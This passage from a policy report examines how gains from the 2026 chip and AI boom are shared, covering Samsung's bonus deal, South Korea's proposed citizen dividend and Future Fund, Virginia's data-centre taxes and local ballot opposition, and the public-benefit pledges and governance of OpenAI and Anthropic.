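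Estimates of the 2026 payout differ widely. Shim and Yang quote a union source's example of a memory worker with a base salary of 80 million won, while Financial News (2026) assumes a salary of 100 million won. *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal* (Sobhan, 2026) gives a single figure for everyone the deal covers.

| Estimate from | Who it describes | Bonus for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
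| Shim and Yang | A memory worker on 80 million won | about 626 million won ($416,000) |
| Financial News | A chip worker on 100 million won | up to about 600 million won |
| Financial News | Staff in loss-making chip units | at least 160 million won |
| Sobhan | Each of about 78,000 employees | about $370,000 |

The formula explains most of the spread. Suppose the chip division earns 300 trillion won, about what forecasters in April expected of the whole company. The calculation is then

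Pool: 10.5% × 300 trillion = 31.5 trillion won

Shared by the whole division: 40% × 31.5 trillion ÷ 78,000 ≈ 162 million won each

Left for the business units: 60% × 31.5 trillion = 18.9 trillion won

The second line matches the minimum for staff in loss-making units. Memory staff receive the same amount plus most of the 18.9 trillion won, so some of them could reach 600 million won. Sobhan's figure of $370,000 looks too high for an average, because the whole pool divided among 78,000 staff is about 404 million won, or $270,000. Unless profits far exceed 300 trillion won, it must describe the better-paid units.

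Nearly 74% of the union members who voted approved the deal, and the strike never took place.

### Phones, suppliers and farms

The union's demand divided Samsung's workforce. About 80% of the union's members worked in chips, and the demand offered little to staff who made phones and appliances. DIGITIMES reports that at the peak around 1,000 people a day, mostly from the phone and appliance division, asked to leave the union. They pointed out that their division had supported the company when chips were losing money. A smaller union for consumer electronics workers asked a court to block the settlement.

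These employees worked for one of the richest companies in the world but were left out of its windfall. Their complaint resembles the one in the Niger Delta, except that they wanted credit for past support rather than for oil under their land. Chip staff in loss-making units did better because they belonged to the division that negotiated. They received at least 160 million won each, which is hard to justify as a reward for results when their own units were losing money, but it helped keep the union together.

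One shareholder group also objected, calling pay linked to operating profit an "illegal dividend", according to Financial News' *Union-Linked Performance Pay Based on Operating Profit Is an Illegal Dividend* (2026). The group argued that staff were taking a cut of profit that belongs to shareholders.

Subcontractors have made their claim mainly through others. Jung (2026) reports in *Should chip tax bonanza be shared with workers, society?* that Yang Kyung-soo, the head of the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions, wants collective bargaining over excess profits to include subcontracted workers. Lee Jong-sun of the state-run Korea Labor and Employment Education Institute argues that big firms' profits rest partly on the labour of workers further down the supply chain. The Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, told its members that profit distribution should not be a subject of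 bargaining. Samsung's settlement covers only its own staff. Subcontractors helped produce the chips, but they couldn't stop production as easily or with as much harm to the country.

On April 28, two weeks before the citizen dividend proposal, Moon Geum-ju, a lawmaker in the ruling Democratic Party, called for part of the gains from the chip boom to go to rural communities as compensation. He argued that farmers and fishermen had sacrificed for the boom by accepting foreign competition under South Korea's free trade agreements.

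The chip workers also opposed part of the government's plan for spreading the benefits of the boom. In July, after Samsung had agreed to build plants in Honam, in the poorer south-west, the union said that 84% of the members it surveyed opposed the project and that it would raise the issue in next year's bargaining (Financial News' *Samsung Group-wide Labor Union Says 84% of Members Oppose Honam Semiconductor Project* (2026)). They may not want to move, but the dispute shows that a union formed to win bonuses can resist other ways of sharing the gains.

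### Kim Yong-beom's "national dividend"

On May 11, with the Samsung talks close to collapse, the president's policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, argued on Facebook that the gains from AI infrastructure came from an industrial base the whole nation had built over half a century, not from the work of any one company, so part of them should go back to all citizens. He proposed calling this principle a "national dividend" and cited Norway's oil fund as a model. Financial News' *Kim Yong-beom* (2026) quotes the post at length.

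Unlike Alaska, which owns oil land, the South Korean state had no ownership claim, so Kim argued that the public had invested in the companies indirectly. South Korean governments supported heavy industry for decades with cheap credit, protected markets and tax breaks. But they supported many other industries too, and critics quoted by Jung note that oil refiners have had large windfalls in past commodity booms. If national investment justifies a public share in chip profits, it presumably justifies one in refining profits too. Kim's post does not specify how large the share should be.

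He also had a practical concern. He wrote that the government had spent its surplus tax revenue during the chip boom of 2021 and 2022 without setting any principles in advance, and that the new boom could be far larger. Alaskans had a similar worry when they created their fund.

Kim suggested using the citizen dividend for young people starting businesses, basic income in farming and fishing areas, support for artists and better pensions. Most of this is ordinary public spending on chosen groups, so the dividend was not necessarily an equal payment to everyone. An equal payment, which is what this report means by a citizen dividend, would have been simpler for people to understand and, if policy feedback works as Pierson describes, easier to defend.

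The next day the Kospi, South Korea's main share index, fell by as much as 5.1%, wiping out more than $300 billion in market value. Many investors thought Kim wanted to tax Samsung and SK hynix, which make up nearly half of the index. Kim then clarified that he meant surplus revenue from existing taxes. He had made this point in his original post, and had written that without such revenue the dividend would be "a fantasy". But he had also written about returning excess profits to society, and Taipei Times reported the post as a proposal for a new tax.

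Foreign funds sold 5.6 trillion won of shares that day, while South Korean individuals bought 6.7 trillion won. The index recovered some of its losses after the clarification and closed at a record the next day. Foreign media cited the post as only one reason for the fall, according to Financial News' *Kim Yong-beom Calls for Sharing AI Gains Through a Universal Citizen Dividend* (2026). The index had also been rising for weeks and had almost reached 8,000, and Samsung's talks with its union were going badly.

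Nine days later, Samsung agreed to give its chip staff 10.5% of the division's profit, and its shares rose by nearly 8%. Shareholders will pay for that deal, whereas Kim's dividend would have cost them nothing beyond the taxes the companies already owed. Investors were also relieved to avoid a strike, so the two reactions aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that investors feared an undefined public claim on profits more than a large private one with a written limit.

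The presidential office called the post a personal opinion. The Democratic Party said the idea needed more study, and the opposition People Power Party demanded Kim's dismissal. Park Su-young, one of its lawmakers, accused him of going a step beyond the unions' bonus demands by handing out corporate profits to everyone "in a socialist manner". Park and Kim both linked the dividend to the bonus dispute, but they disagreed over whether the unions' demands made the dividend more reasonable or showed where both would lead.

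### Solidarity wages and a savings fund

By June the government had several competing ideas. The Asia Business Daily's *In the Age of AI, Who Owns the 'Excess'?* lists what each minister wanted. *Chipmakers face pressure to share 'excess profits' despite investment pledge* (Nam, 2026) describes proposals from outside the cabinet.

| Proposal | Who proposed it | Where the money comes from | Who benefits |
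|---|---|---|---|
| Social solidarity wage | Labour minister Kim Young-hoon | Chipmakers' profits | Workers elsewhere, especially at smaller firms |
| Korea Future Investment Corporation | Finance minister Koo Yun-cheol | Surplus tax revenue | Future generations, through a sovereign wealth fund |
| Reinvestment | Industry minister Kim Jung-kwan | Company profits | Companies and, indirectly, the economy |
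| National wealth fund with a dividend | Oh Jun-ho, a former leader of the Basic Income Party | 100 trillion won of extra tax and other gains | Every citizen, with more than 600,000 won each after 30 years |

The labour minister took the idea of a solidarity wage from the Nordic countries. From the 1950s, Swedish unions bargained for equal pay for similar work at different companies, which held wages down at the most profitable firms. South Korean chip workers had just won the opposite, with pay tied to their own employer's profits. To bring in a solidarity wage, the government would have to persuade either these workers to accept less or companies to pay suppliers more. Kim Gi-seung, an economist at Pusan National University, told Jung that current law doesn't let a third party set pay at particular firms.

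President Lee Jae Myung was more sympathetic to a cash payment than his office had been in May. He told The Economist that using part of the excess profits for a form of basic income could be a "very useful" policy option. But the ministries preferred saving. DW reported that in July Lee's chief of staff, Kang Hoon-sik, announced a "Future Response Fund" for large national projects and support for younger people. The government included the fund in its 2027 budget proposal.

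The government now distinguishes surplus tax revenue from what officials call windfall revenue, and the difference matters for any dividend. *Chip boom set to push Korea's excess tax revenue above $37 billion* (Jun, 2026) explains that windfall revenue is whatever exceeds a baseline that grows at the average rate of the past ten years. If the baseline for a year is 400 trillion won, and the government forecasts 500 trillion and collects 510 trillion, the surplus over the forecast is only 10 trillion, but the windfall is 110 trillion.

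A dividend paid only from surplus tax revenue would shrink as soon as forecasts accounted for the boom. The original tax revenue forecast for 2026 was 390.2 trillion won. The government raised it to 415.4 trillion in April, and by September officials expected more than 465 trillion. Each revision turned a surplus into ordinary income in the next budget. The ten-year baseline is harder for officials to influence, although a long boom will gradually raise it.

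Income tax receipts rose by 12.2 trillion won in the first seven months of 2026, partly because of larger bonuses. Corporate tax receipts rose by only 4.4 trillion won, but that figure understates what the companies will contribute because it predates the chipmakers' large interim tax payments. The government taxes bonuses, so paying chip workers more also raises some money for the public.

Parliament passed the budget on December 2, after the two main parties made a last-minute deal on the fund. The People Power Party had wanted to use the extra revenue to repay debt. It accepted the fund in return for a cut, from 30% to 20%, in the share of the fund's spending that the government can change without parliament's approval, according to The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027* (2026). The bill also allows the government to use spare money from the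 fund to redeem bonds. The opposition's distrust of the government therefore led to stricter rules for the fund, much as distrust of politicians did in Alaska.

The Future Fund is expected to start with 201.5 trillion won, including 39.2 trillion won of surplus tax revenue (The Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026)). That is about 3.9 million won per resident, but nobody receives a payment from the fund.

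On November 30 the Democratic Party's chairman, Kim Min-seok, revived the dividend idea under a new name when he suggested using surplus tax revenue for a "K-Bonus" for all citizens. He argued that the boom was not reaching households. Real household income fell 2.1% in the third quarter from a year earlier, and retail sales fell 4.2% in October alone. An editorial in Segye Ilbo (2026) called the idea a sign of chronic dependence on public spending and recalled the trouble that Kim Yong-beom, by then the former policy chief, had caused six months earlier.

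One version would pay roughly 150,000 won ($114) per person, using about 7.8 trillion won, or 20% of the fund's planned spending for 2027. The example memory worker's bonus is about 4,000 times as large. Rhie Sang-min of the Fiscal Reform Institute says in *Chip boom, shrinking incomes* (Kim, 2026) that even this version would not work, because the government may use the 20% flexibility only for existing programmes. A new payment would need a supplementary budget and another vote in parliament. The People Power Party calls the plan an attempt to buy votes and warns that it would add to inflation while the central bank is raising interest rates.

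Samsung's chip staff have a bonus formula that lasts until 2035 and a union to defend it. The citizen dividend is still a proposal, and parliament could approve it for one year and not renew it the next.

### What pollsters asked

In the best-known poll, which the polling company Realmeter ran in late April, 69.3% of South Koreans surveyed called the Samsung union's bonus demand and strike plan inappropriate, while 18.5% called them appropriate. Jo (2026), in *Seven in 10 people say Samsung Electronics labor union strike is inappropriate*, reports that majorities in every age group and region disapproved. Disapproval was highest, at 80.7%, in Gwangju and Jeolla, the south-western region that usually votes for the Democratic Party, so it was not just a conservative reaction to unions.

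The wording makes it hard to tell what people objected to. Respondents could call the demands "inappropriate" because they were excessive and could damage the industry, or "appropriate" because workers had a right to ask for compensation. Neither answer fit people who thought the money should go to suppliers or the public. Realmeter also asked what would worry people most if production stopped. A third chose a loss of confidence in the country's chip industry, and about a quarter chose financial strain on suppliers and the wider economy. These answers don't show whether people thought the bonuses were fair, because the question was about the strike.

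On the eve of Labour Day, President Lee warned that unions making excessive demands would hurt other workers by turning the public against them, according to Financial News. People can disapprove of insiders' gains without wanting to share them with everyone, and some respondents probably wanted Samsung to keep the money for new plants.

No pollster seems to have published a national survey on the dividend itself. Lee's approval rating rose 0.8 points to 60.5% in the week of Kim Yong-beom's post (The Asia Business Daily, *President Lee’s Approval Rating at 60.5%*, 2026), but the change was within the margin of error and the president's office had disowned the idea within a day. The closest earlier measure is a 2020 Realmeter poll, in which 48.6% supported a basic income for all citizens and 42.8% opposed it, mostly because of its cost and higher taxes (Kang, *Basic Income Debate Tightens...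 Support 48.6% vs Oppose 42.8%*). A dividend from surplus tax revenue would avoid part of that objection, so it might be more popular. But the 2020 poll was taken during the pandemic and asked about a permanent minimum allowance, so it is a weak guide to opinion on a payment of 150,000 won.

### Taiwan paid twice

Taiwan has already done what Kim Min-seok suggests. It paid every citizen NT$6,000 (about $200) in 2023 and NT$10,000 (about $320) from November 2025. Both payments came from surplus tax revenue that the chip industry had helped produce. The government at first resisted the second payment because it wanted the money for defence and other purposes, but opposition parties controlled the legislature and wrote the payment into law.

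TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, had shared profits with its staff for many years before these payments. Its bonuses for 2024 came to about NT$140 billion, while Taiwan's 2025 payment to citizens cost about NT$236 billion. In South Korea the bonuses would be larger than the citizen payment, with a Samsung bonus pool of perhaps 31.5 trillion won and a K-Bonus of 7.8 trillion won.

The Taiwanese payments followed a tax surplus and competition between parties, not a strike or bonus dispute. They were one-off, so Taiwan still has no standing benefit-sharing scheme. South Korea has a permanent fund but does not pay cash to citizens from it. The main right-of-centre party in Taiwan pushed for cash payments, while its South Korean counterpart opposes them, which suggests that a party's view of such payments depends a good deal on whether it is in government.

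### Did the bonuses lead to the dividend?

The SK hynix deal almost certainly prompted Samsung's dispute. Samsung's workers joined the union after the deal, asked for the same kind of formula and cited their rivals' bonuses as the reason. It is much less clear that either dispute prompted the dividend proposal.

Samsung's settlement came nine days after Kim Yong-beom's post, so it can't have prompted the post. The union's demands and SK hynix's payouts could have, and Kim was clearly worried that the gains were going to a few. But he gave the coming tax revenue as his main reason for proposing a dividend, and he had written about record receipts before he mentioned one. A boom that raises profits will raise both bonuses and taxes, so people would argue over both at about the same time even if neither argument affected the other.

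The ruling party also had the idea long before the bonuses. Lee campaigned for a universal basic income in the 2022 presidential election. In July 2025, two months before the SK hynix deal, his government gave every citizen spending vouchers worth at least 150,000 won, the amount analysts now suggest for the K-Bonus. The bonuses may have given people who already supported cash payments a new argument without persuading anyone else.

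The boom of 2021 and 2022 also produced surplus tax revenue, but it led to no serious proposal for a dividend from chip money. This fits the view that large and visible insider gains made the difference in 2026. But the recent boom is also far bigger. Samsung and SK hynix earned a combined 245 trillion won in the first half of 2026, and annual tax revenue was on course to exceed the 2022 record by about 70 trillion won. With so much more money to distribute, a government already in favour of basic income might have proposed a dividend even if chip workers had received no bonuses.

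## Data centres and the places that host them

South Korea's government treats a new chip plant as a prize for the region that gets it, but many Americans see data centres, the buildings full of servers that run AI models, as a burden. On November 3, 2026, opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Data centres can pay a lot of local tax, and one Virginia county collects enough from them to make its residents insiders in the AI boom. Many of those residents still want construction to stop.

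### What Loudoun County collects

Loudoun County, outside Washington, DC, has the world's largest cluster of data centres. They should bring the county $1.3 billion in tax this year, according to *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026). That is about $3,000 for each of roughly 440,000 residents, two and a half times Alaska's 2026 dividend. Data centres account for 45% of local taxes and 69% of this year's growth in those taxes, according to *FY 2027 Budget* (Loudoun Coalition, 2026), a presentation on the county's finances.

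Much of the money comes from the servers, because the county taxes business equipment each year at $4.15 per $100 of assessed value. If a company installs $100 million of servers, and the county values them at 50% of their cost in the first year and ten points less each year after that, the tax falls from about $2.1 million in the first year to about $0.4 million in the fifth, for a total of $6.2 million over the five years. Companies replace servers roughly every five years, so the revenue lasts only while they keep buying. The county set up a reserve fund in 2023 to guard against swings in this income, and put $47.7 million into it in one recent budget, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*.

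A household's gain is harder to estimate. The county's economic development chief, Buddy Rizer, calculates that the average homeowner saves $3,531 a year, because the property tax rate fell from $1.285 per $100 in the 2012 budget year to $0.805 in 2026 (Rizer 2025). His figure applies the old rate to today's house prices, which have risen so much that the county could have cut the rate somewhat without collecting any less from each home. *Data Centers Help Local Communities* (2026), from the technology industry group NetChoice, estimates that without data centres the typical bill would have to rise by about $5,800 a year to maintain current services. But a county without data centre revenue would probably have spent less.

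Neither figure appears on homeowners' bills. Loudoun's budget this year kept the tax rate at $0.805, but the average bill still rose by about $141 because home values went up, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun County Adopts $5.4 Billion FY2027 Budget, Cuts Vehicle Tax Rate*. The county cut its vehicle tax to offset the increase. Neighbouring Prince William County expects about $550 million from data centres, 28% of its general tax revenue, but its first budget proposal would have raised the average household's costs by about $203 (Potomac Local, 2026). The county then lowered the rate, which left the average bill at $5,114 (Prince William County's *FY2027 Budget*), roughly the same as the year before.

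Cutting the rate also gives money back to the data centres. Businesses own 51% of Loudoun's taxable real estate by value, so they receive about half of any cut. A supervisor in Louisa County, Virginia, told Cville Right Now that, for this reason, he would never support cutting the real estate rate. He hoped to send residents rebates while businesses paid in full. Henrico County chose another visible use for data centre tax, a fund that helps first-time buyers with their down payments. The fund had completed 85 purchases by this autumn, according to Royal Examiner's *As Virginia Officials Weigh Data Center Pushback, Report Details Industry’s Public Service Funding*.

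### Who bears the costs

Virginia as a whole has gained much less than Loudoun. The state exempts data centre equipment from sales tax, and the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) values the exemption at $1.94 billion in the 2025 budget year, or about $220 per Virginian. The department expects that year's investment to produce $0.99 billion in state tax over five years and $2.08 billion for local governments. On the $100 million of servers in the example above, the public gives up about $5.9 million in sales tax, most of which would have gone to the state, and the county collects $6.2 million.

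Whether the state loses depends on how many data centres would have come anyway. If a company would have built elsewhere without the exemption, the state gave up nothing and gained the other taxes the company pays. If the company was coming regardless, the exemption was a gift. Suppose the whole exemption is the state's loss and a fraction x of the investment would have come without it. Without an exemption, the state would collect

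x × ($0.99 billion + $1.94 billion)

That exceeds $0.99 billion once x passes about 34%. The department assumes x is 10%, based on a 2019 review by the state legislature's watchdog, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC). If that is right, the exemption pays for itself several times over. But it has grown far beyond what legislators expected. According to The Commonwealth Institute, the state forecast in 2016 that the exemption would cost $56.6 million in 2021, and five companies have received 82% of the benefit. JLARC estimates that each dollar of forgone revenue brought in 48 cents of additional state revenue.

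Virginia's legislators argued over the exemption for months in 2026 and nearly shut down the state government. They kept it and added a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on the electricity data centres use, according to a law firm's briefing (Wingfield, 2026). A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours and would owe about $9.6 million. The tax can raise at most $600 million a year and ends in June 2028.

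Data centres also raise electricity bills far beyond the counties that host them. PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states, including Virginia and Ohio, holds auctions to secure enough power plants for peak demand. Its independent market monitor calculated that data centres added $9.3 billion to the cost of the 2025–26 auction, 63% of the total. That is about $140 for each of the roughly 67 million people PJM serves, though businesses pay some of it. A family in Pennsylvania therefore helps pay for Loudoun's data centres' power supply without getting any of Loudoun's tax revenue. In 2024 JLARC projected that by 2040 a typical customer of Virginia's largest utility could pay $14 to $37 more a month because of data centre demand.

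Water use varies a lot between sites. JLARC found that most Virginia data centres use no more water than a large office building, but Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. The city went to court to keep that figure from a newspaper before releasing it, which is unlikely to have helped residents trust the arrangement. Noise bothers fewer people, but it is difficult to fix once a data centre stands next to houses, according to a JLARC presentation.

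Data centres create few permanent jobs for the places that host them. Operators in Virginia reported 1,610 new jobs in the 2025 budget year on an investment of $48.6 billion, or about one job for every $30 million. Construction employs many more people, but only temporarily.

### The Bay Area, host to the companies

The San Francisco area hosts AI companies' staff more than their machines, so the gains come mainly as income tax. California's top rate is 13.3%. If all of Anthropic's staff lived there, and their awards all became income at the offer price, the $227 billion would produce about $30 billion in tax over several years, or roughly $770 per Californian. The true figure will be lower because some staff live elsewhere. Expected revenue could also change quickly. In 2012 state forecasters expected nearly $2 billion from Facebook's listing, but the shares then lost half their value within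 four months.

This money goes to the state, which spends about 40% of its general fund on schools and community colleges. San Francisco has no income tax. It gains from higher house prices mainly when homes are sold, because California caps the yearly rise in a home's taxable value at 2% until the home changes ownership. The state constitution requires California to put unusually high receipts from capital gains towards reserves and debt, but stock units count as wages, so much of the first Anthropic money would not fall under that rule.

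KQED's *Real Estate, Climate and Wild Parties?* (2026) observes that prices for everything from coffee to apartments get pegged to tech workers' pay. A tenant whose $3,000 monthly rent rises by 5% pays $1,800 more every year, far more than a one-time $770 in extra public spending. A neighbour who owns her home gets richer from the same boom, so the Bay Area contains both insiders and losers, sometimes in the same building. Local giving might make up some of the difference, since Anthropic's founders have pledged most of their wealth to charity, but donors who care most about malaria or AI safety may give little locally.

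### Forty of forty-one

According to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), CNBC counted 41 local measures in 10 states on November 3 and described them all as restrictions on construction. *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures* (Bonatesta, 2026) gives a breakdown that shows more variety.

| What voters did | Measures |
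|---|---|
| Approved full or partial bans | 17 |
| Approved six-month moratoriums (all in Maine) | 3 |
| Approved conditions such as zoning rules, public votes or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Rejected rezoning or other steps towards construction | 6 |
| Took the opponents' side on a non-binding question | 9 |
| Rejected a review requirement (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 |

A local measure usually reaches the ballot because somebody objects to a project or expects one, so the near-clean sweep exaggerates how hostile the average American town is. But opposition isn't limited to these towns. In October, a university poll found that 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures and already has more than 200 data centres, so its residents are familiar with them.

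Voters gave mostly practical reasons, such as electricity costs, land use and local control (Betz, 2026, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*), though nobody asked them about AI fortunes. The American think tank Third Way found that opposition owed less to feelings about AI than to "anger and distrust of large corporations and government". *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026) quotes that finding alongside a British poll in which only 7% expected the benefits of AI to be shared fairly across society. If Third Way is right, opponents may also distrust a government that offers them a dividend.

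State politicians have followed. Texas governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, ordered a pause on data centre approvals in August. Virginia legislators have prepared several moratorium bills for their January session. In September, Loudoun's supervisors delayed a vote on halting 23 projects (Fitzgerald and Yurrita 2026), and they were also weighing a pause on all new applications. Juli Briskman, a supervisor, said that residents had "basically been begging us to do something". Loudoun welcomed data centres for many years, but collecting $3,000 per resident has evidently not been enough to keep its residents' consent.

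### Does payment buy consent?

The best-known evidence that offering payment can reduce support comes from Switzerland. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed 305 residents of an area where planners wanted to store nuclear waste. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) summarises the results. When the researchers asked only whether people would accept the site, 50.8% said yes. When they added that the Swiss parliament would compensate every resident yearly, acceptance fell to 24.6%. Raising the offer, to as much as $8,700 per person, made no difference. In a second survey, of 206 people, acceptance fell from 41.0% to 27.4%.

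Frey and Oberholzer-Gee argued that people who had been willing to accept the site out of civic duty stopped seeing it as a duty once they were offered money, an effect economists call crowding out. Another possibility is that people took the offer as a sign that the site was dangerous. Few respondents reported reasoning this way, but they may not have been aware of it. Respondents might also have been trying to show the interviewer that they couldn't be bought.

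In an actual vote, however, residents of Wolfenschiessen, the host village, later backed the project with annual payments to the community on offer. Voters in the surrounding canton blocked it in 1995 by about 52% to 48%. Survey answers about compensation are therefore a poor guide to what people will do when the money is real.

German researchers found a similar pattern in a large randomised experiment on new power lines, *Does financial compensation increase the acceptance of power lines?* (2017). Offering money to the community had no effect on acceptance, and offering it to individuals lowered acceptance. This choice was also hypothetical. Payment tends to look more effective in studies of people who already live with the equipment. For *Attitudes of U.S. Wind Turbine Neighbors* (2019), Hoen and colleagues surveyed 1,705 Americans living within five miles of a wind turbine. Only 8% had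 a negative view, and people who received payments tended to be more positive. But many of those people had chosen to lease their land for turbines, so they probably already liked the idea.

Norway has paid host communities for more than a century. Municipalities with hydropower plants can buy up to 10% of the power at roughly the cost of production, and they also collect licence fees and property tax. Since 2017, places with fish farms have received a share of what companies pay for new licences. These benefits are legal rights, so nobody has to negotiate them during a protest. Onshore wind had no comparable arrangement when it expanded in the 2010s, and in 2019 the government dropped its national plan for wind farms after local protests. It has since introduced a levy on wind power that goes to the host municipalities.

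The contrast suggests, but doesn't prove, that payment works better as a standing entitlement. Hydropower also brought jobs and industry to remote valleys, and payments didn't prevent the mass protests led by the indigenous Sami people against the Alta dam around 1980.

American data centre companies have mostly made their offers one project at a time. According to NetChoice, Amazon has committed more than $15 million a year for 15 years to schools in Marysville, Ohio, and over $7 million to Montgomery County, Missouri. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates that cover the full cost of supplying its data centres and to stop asking for local property tax breaks. These offers did not prevent November's results, although nobody knows how the same towns would have voted without them.

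The ballots do show how voters reacted to particular terms. Voters in Ashville, Ohio, rejected a summary of terms that would have guided the village's negotiations with the developer EdgeConneX. Voters in Perry, Ohio, approved a rule that developers seeking certain tax incentives must give the community financial guarantees. Grove City, Ohio, and Janesville, Wisconsin, now require a public vote on some large projects. People in Perry, Grove City and Janesville accepted the possibility of a data centre but wanted more control over the conditions. That fits the Norwegian experience better than the idea that any payment offends people.

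### Local shares and national ones

Gains that are large for one county are small when shared across the country. Loudoun's $1.3 billion would come to less than $4 per American. A national dividend would have to draw on company profits or share values, which are much larger than what a county can collect by taxing servers. Local sharing also sends money to places that happen to have land and power lines. Loudoun is one of the richest counties in the United States, and most of the people whose electricity bills have risen live elsewhere.

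Local and national schemes can compete for the same money. Virginia's electricity tax falls mostly on data centres in Loudoun and Prince William counties, as Burke Connection's *$207B Virginia Budget with Landmark Data Center Tax* notes, while the revenue pays for services across the state. Companies consider both state and county taxes when deciding where to build, so if the state takes more, the county may have to take less to attract the next project. States also compete with one another for data centres, which is how Virginia ended up with an exemption worth nearly $2 billion a year. Companies couldn't avoid a federal tax by choosing another state.

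So far, host regions have been less protective of their gains than Samsung's union, which resisted plans for plants in Honam. The Loudoun County Democratic Committee's *Statement of Support for Eliminating Tax Exemptions for Data Center Equipment* backs ending the state exemption, even though the exemption attracts investment that benefits the county. Loudoun Coalition wants the county to depend less on data centre tax. Neither group speaks for the county government, which would have to replace 45% of its local tax revenue if the data centres left.

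Local sharing could still help a national scheme by giving people experience of receiving a fair share. Voters in Brazil's oil towns, where public money brought residents very little, may have learned not to expect one. Homebuyers in Henrico, by contrast, can name the fund that helped them. One of them, a nursing student, told reporters that she had no strong feelings about data centres but thought any place that approves them should make sure they pay for programmes like hers.

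The Swiss and German results matter for how a government presents a national dividend. Byrne, a British member of parliament, wants the public to own a share of the gains in return for faster grid connections and other help with building data centres. If a government presents a dividend as compensation for accepting a data centre nearby, some people may take this as an admission that the data centre will harm them. An equal payment to everyone, wherever they live, doesn't compensate anyone for living near a data centre, so it might avoid that reaction. Researchers could test this by describing the same dividend both ways to randomly chosen groups.

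## Company pledges and public-ownership bills

Loudoun County can count on a share of the AI boom because Virginia law lets it tax the servers. Most plans for sharing the gains with a whole country lack that legal backing, because they are either promises that AI companies could change or proposals that no legislature has passed. The stakes in these plans range from 5% to 50%, but who controls the shares and who could take them back matter at least as much as their size.

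### Two earlier promises

O'Keefe and colleagues meant their Windfall Clause to be a binding contract that companies would sign before anyone knew which of them would win. In their example, a company would pay 1% of its profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, and 20% of profits in the next band. If the lower threshold is now about $120 billion, a company that earned $200 billion in a year would owe 1% of $80 billion, or $800 million, which is about 10 cents for each person in the world. Payments would become large only once a company earned more than about $1.2 trillion a year, where the 20% rate begins. No leading AI company has announced signing such a contract.

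When OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped its first outside investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to the nonprofit that controlled the company. If a $10 million stake had produced $3 billion, the investor would have received $1 billion and the nonprofit $2 billion. In 2023 The Economist reported that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would double it in about four years.

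OpenAI scrapped the cap in October 2025, after long talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and gave its investors ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, then worth around $130 billion, and can claim more shares if OpenAI's value grows more than tenfold over 15 years. In exchange for about a quarter of the company, however well the company does, the foundation gave up a claim on nearly everything above the cap. That is a good bargain if OpenAI is merely very successful, but a poor one if AI companies end up earning a large part of the world's income, which is the case the cap was designed for.

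The foundation appoints OpenAI's board and must use its assets for charitable purposes, so its stake is fairly secure. But no member of the public has a right to any of the money.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

On October 18, eight days before it filed to go public, Anthropic announced that it would commit 5% of its shares to a new fund (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). It then contributed 846,840,960 shares, 5% of the total at the end of June, counting options and other awards. These were worth about $70 billion at the offer price of $83. According to Anthropic's closing figures (2026), the company sold about 1.42 billion new shares in the listing and a private sale alongside it, which reduced the fund's stake to about 4.6%.

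The board may add shares worth up to 2% of the company each time the share price rises 50% above the last milestone, starting from $83. The first three milestones are $124.50, $186.75 and about $280. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), a comparison of the announcement with the listing documents on a website built with Claude, explains that the shares must close above a milestone on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days and have a ten-day average above it. If the price settled at $124.50, the original stake would be worth about $105 billion, and an extra 2% would add about $46 billion.

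Anthropic presents this rule as an alternative to the escalating share awards that technology companies give their executives. It resembles the award SpaceX gave Musk, except that the shares go to a fund instead of the chief executive. But Anthropic's board can decline to add any shares to the fund, whereas an executive could sue a company that withheld promised shares.

The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic's accounts don't treat the shares the fund holds as outstanding, which makes economic sense because a company hasn't given away shares it still holds. The public gains only when the fund donates shares or sells them and gives away the proceeds.

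Anthropic says it chose this form over a tax-exempt charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving. It mentions large donations to nonprofits and "direct distributions to specific populations", and gives the effect of AI on workers as an example of what the fund might address. A US charity would find it hard to justify equal payments to everyone, rich people included, so this form leaves room for a citizen dividend. It also weakens the commitment, because a charity could not hand its assets back to the donor, but nothing Anthropic has published so far would prevent its subsidiary from returning assets to Anthropic.

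Anthropic's board will choose who gets the fund's money until the company decides how to govern the fund. The October announcement made the 5% subject to stockholder approval, but Token Runner found no mention of a vote in the later filing. Anthropic also promised in the announcement that the fund's Anthropic shares would not pay for lobbying or political giving, but it did not repeat that pledge in the filing.

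### Who controls Anthropic's board

A government that wanted a say over Anthropic would have to deal with an unusual set of owners. The seven founders own roughly a tenth of the company but hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a special share. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) assigns that share to a company they own together. The form also describes the powers of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and are meant to keep the company to its public mission.

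The trust elects three of the seven directors. Shareholders elect another three, and the founders can decide those seats on their own. The trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, has to agree, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. So the trust may need the founders' consent to choose a majority of the board.

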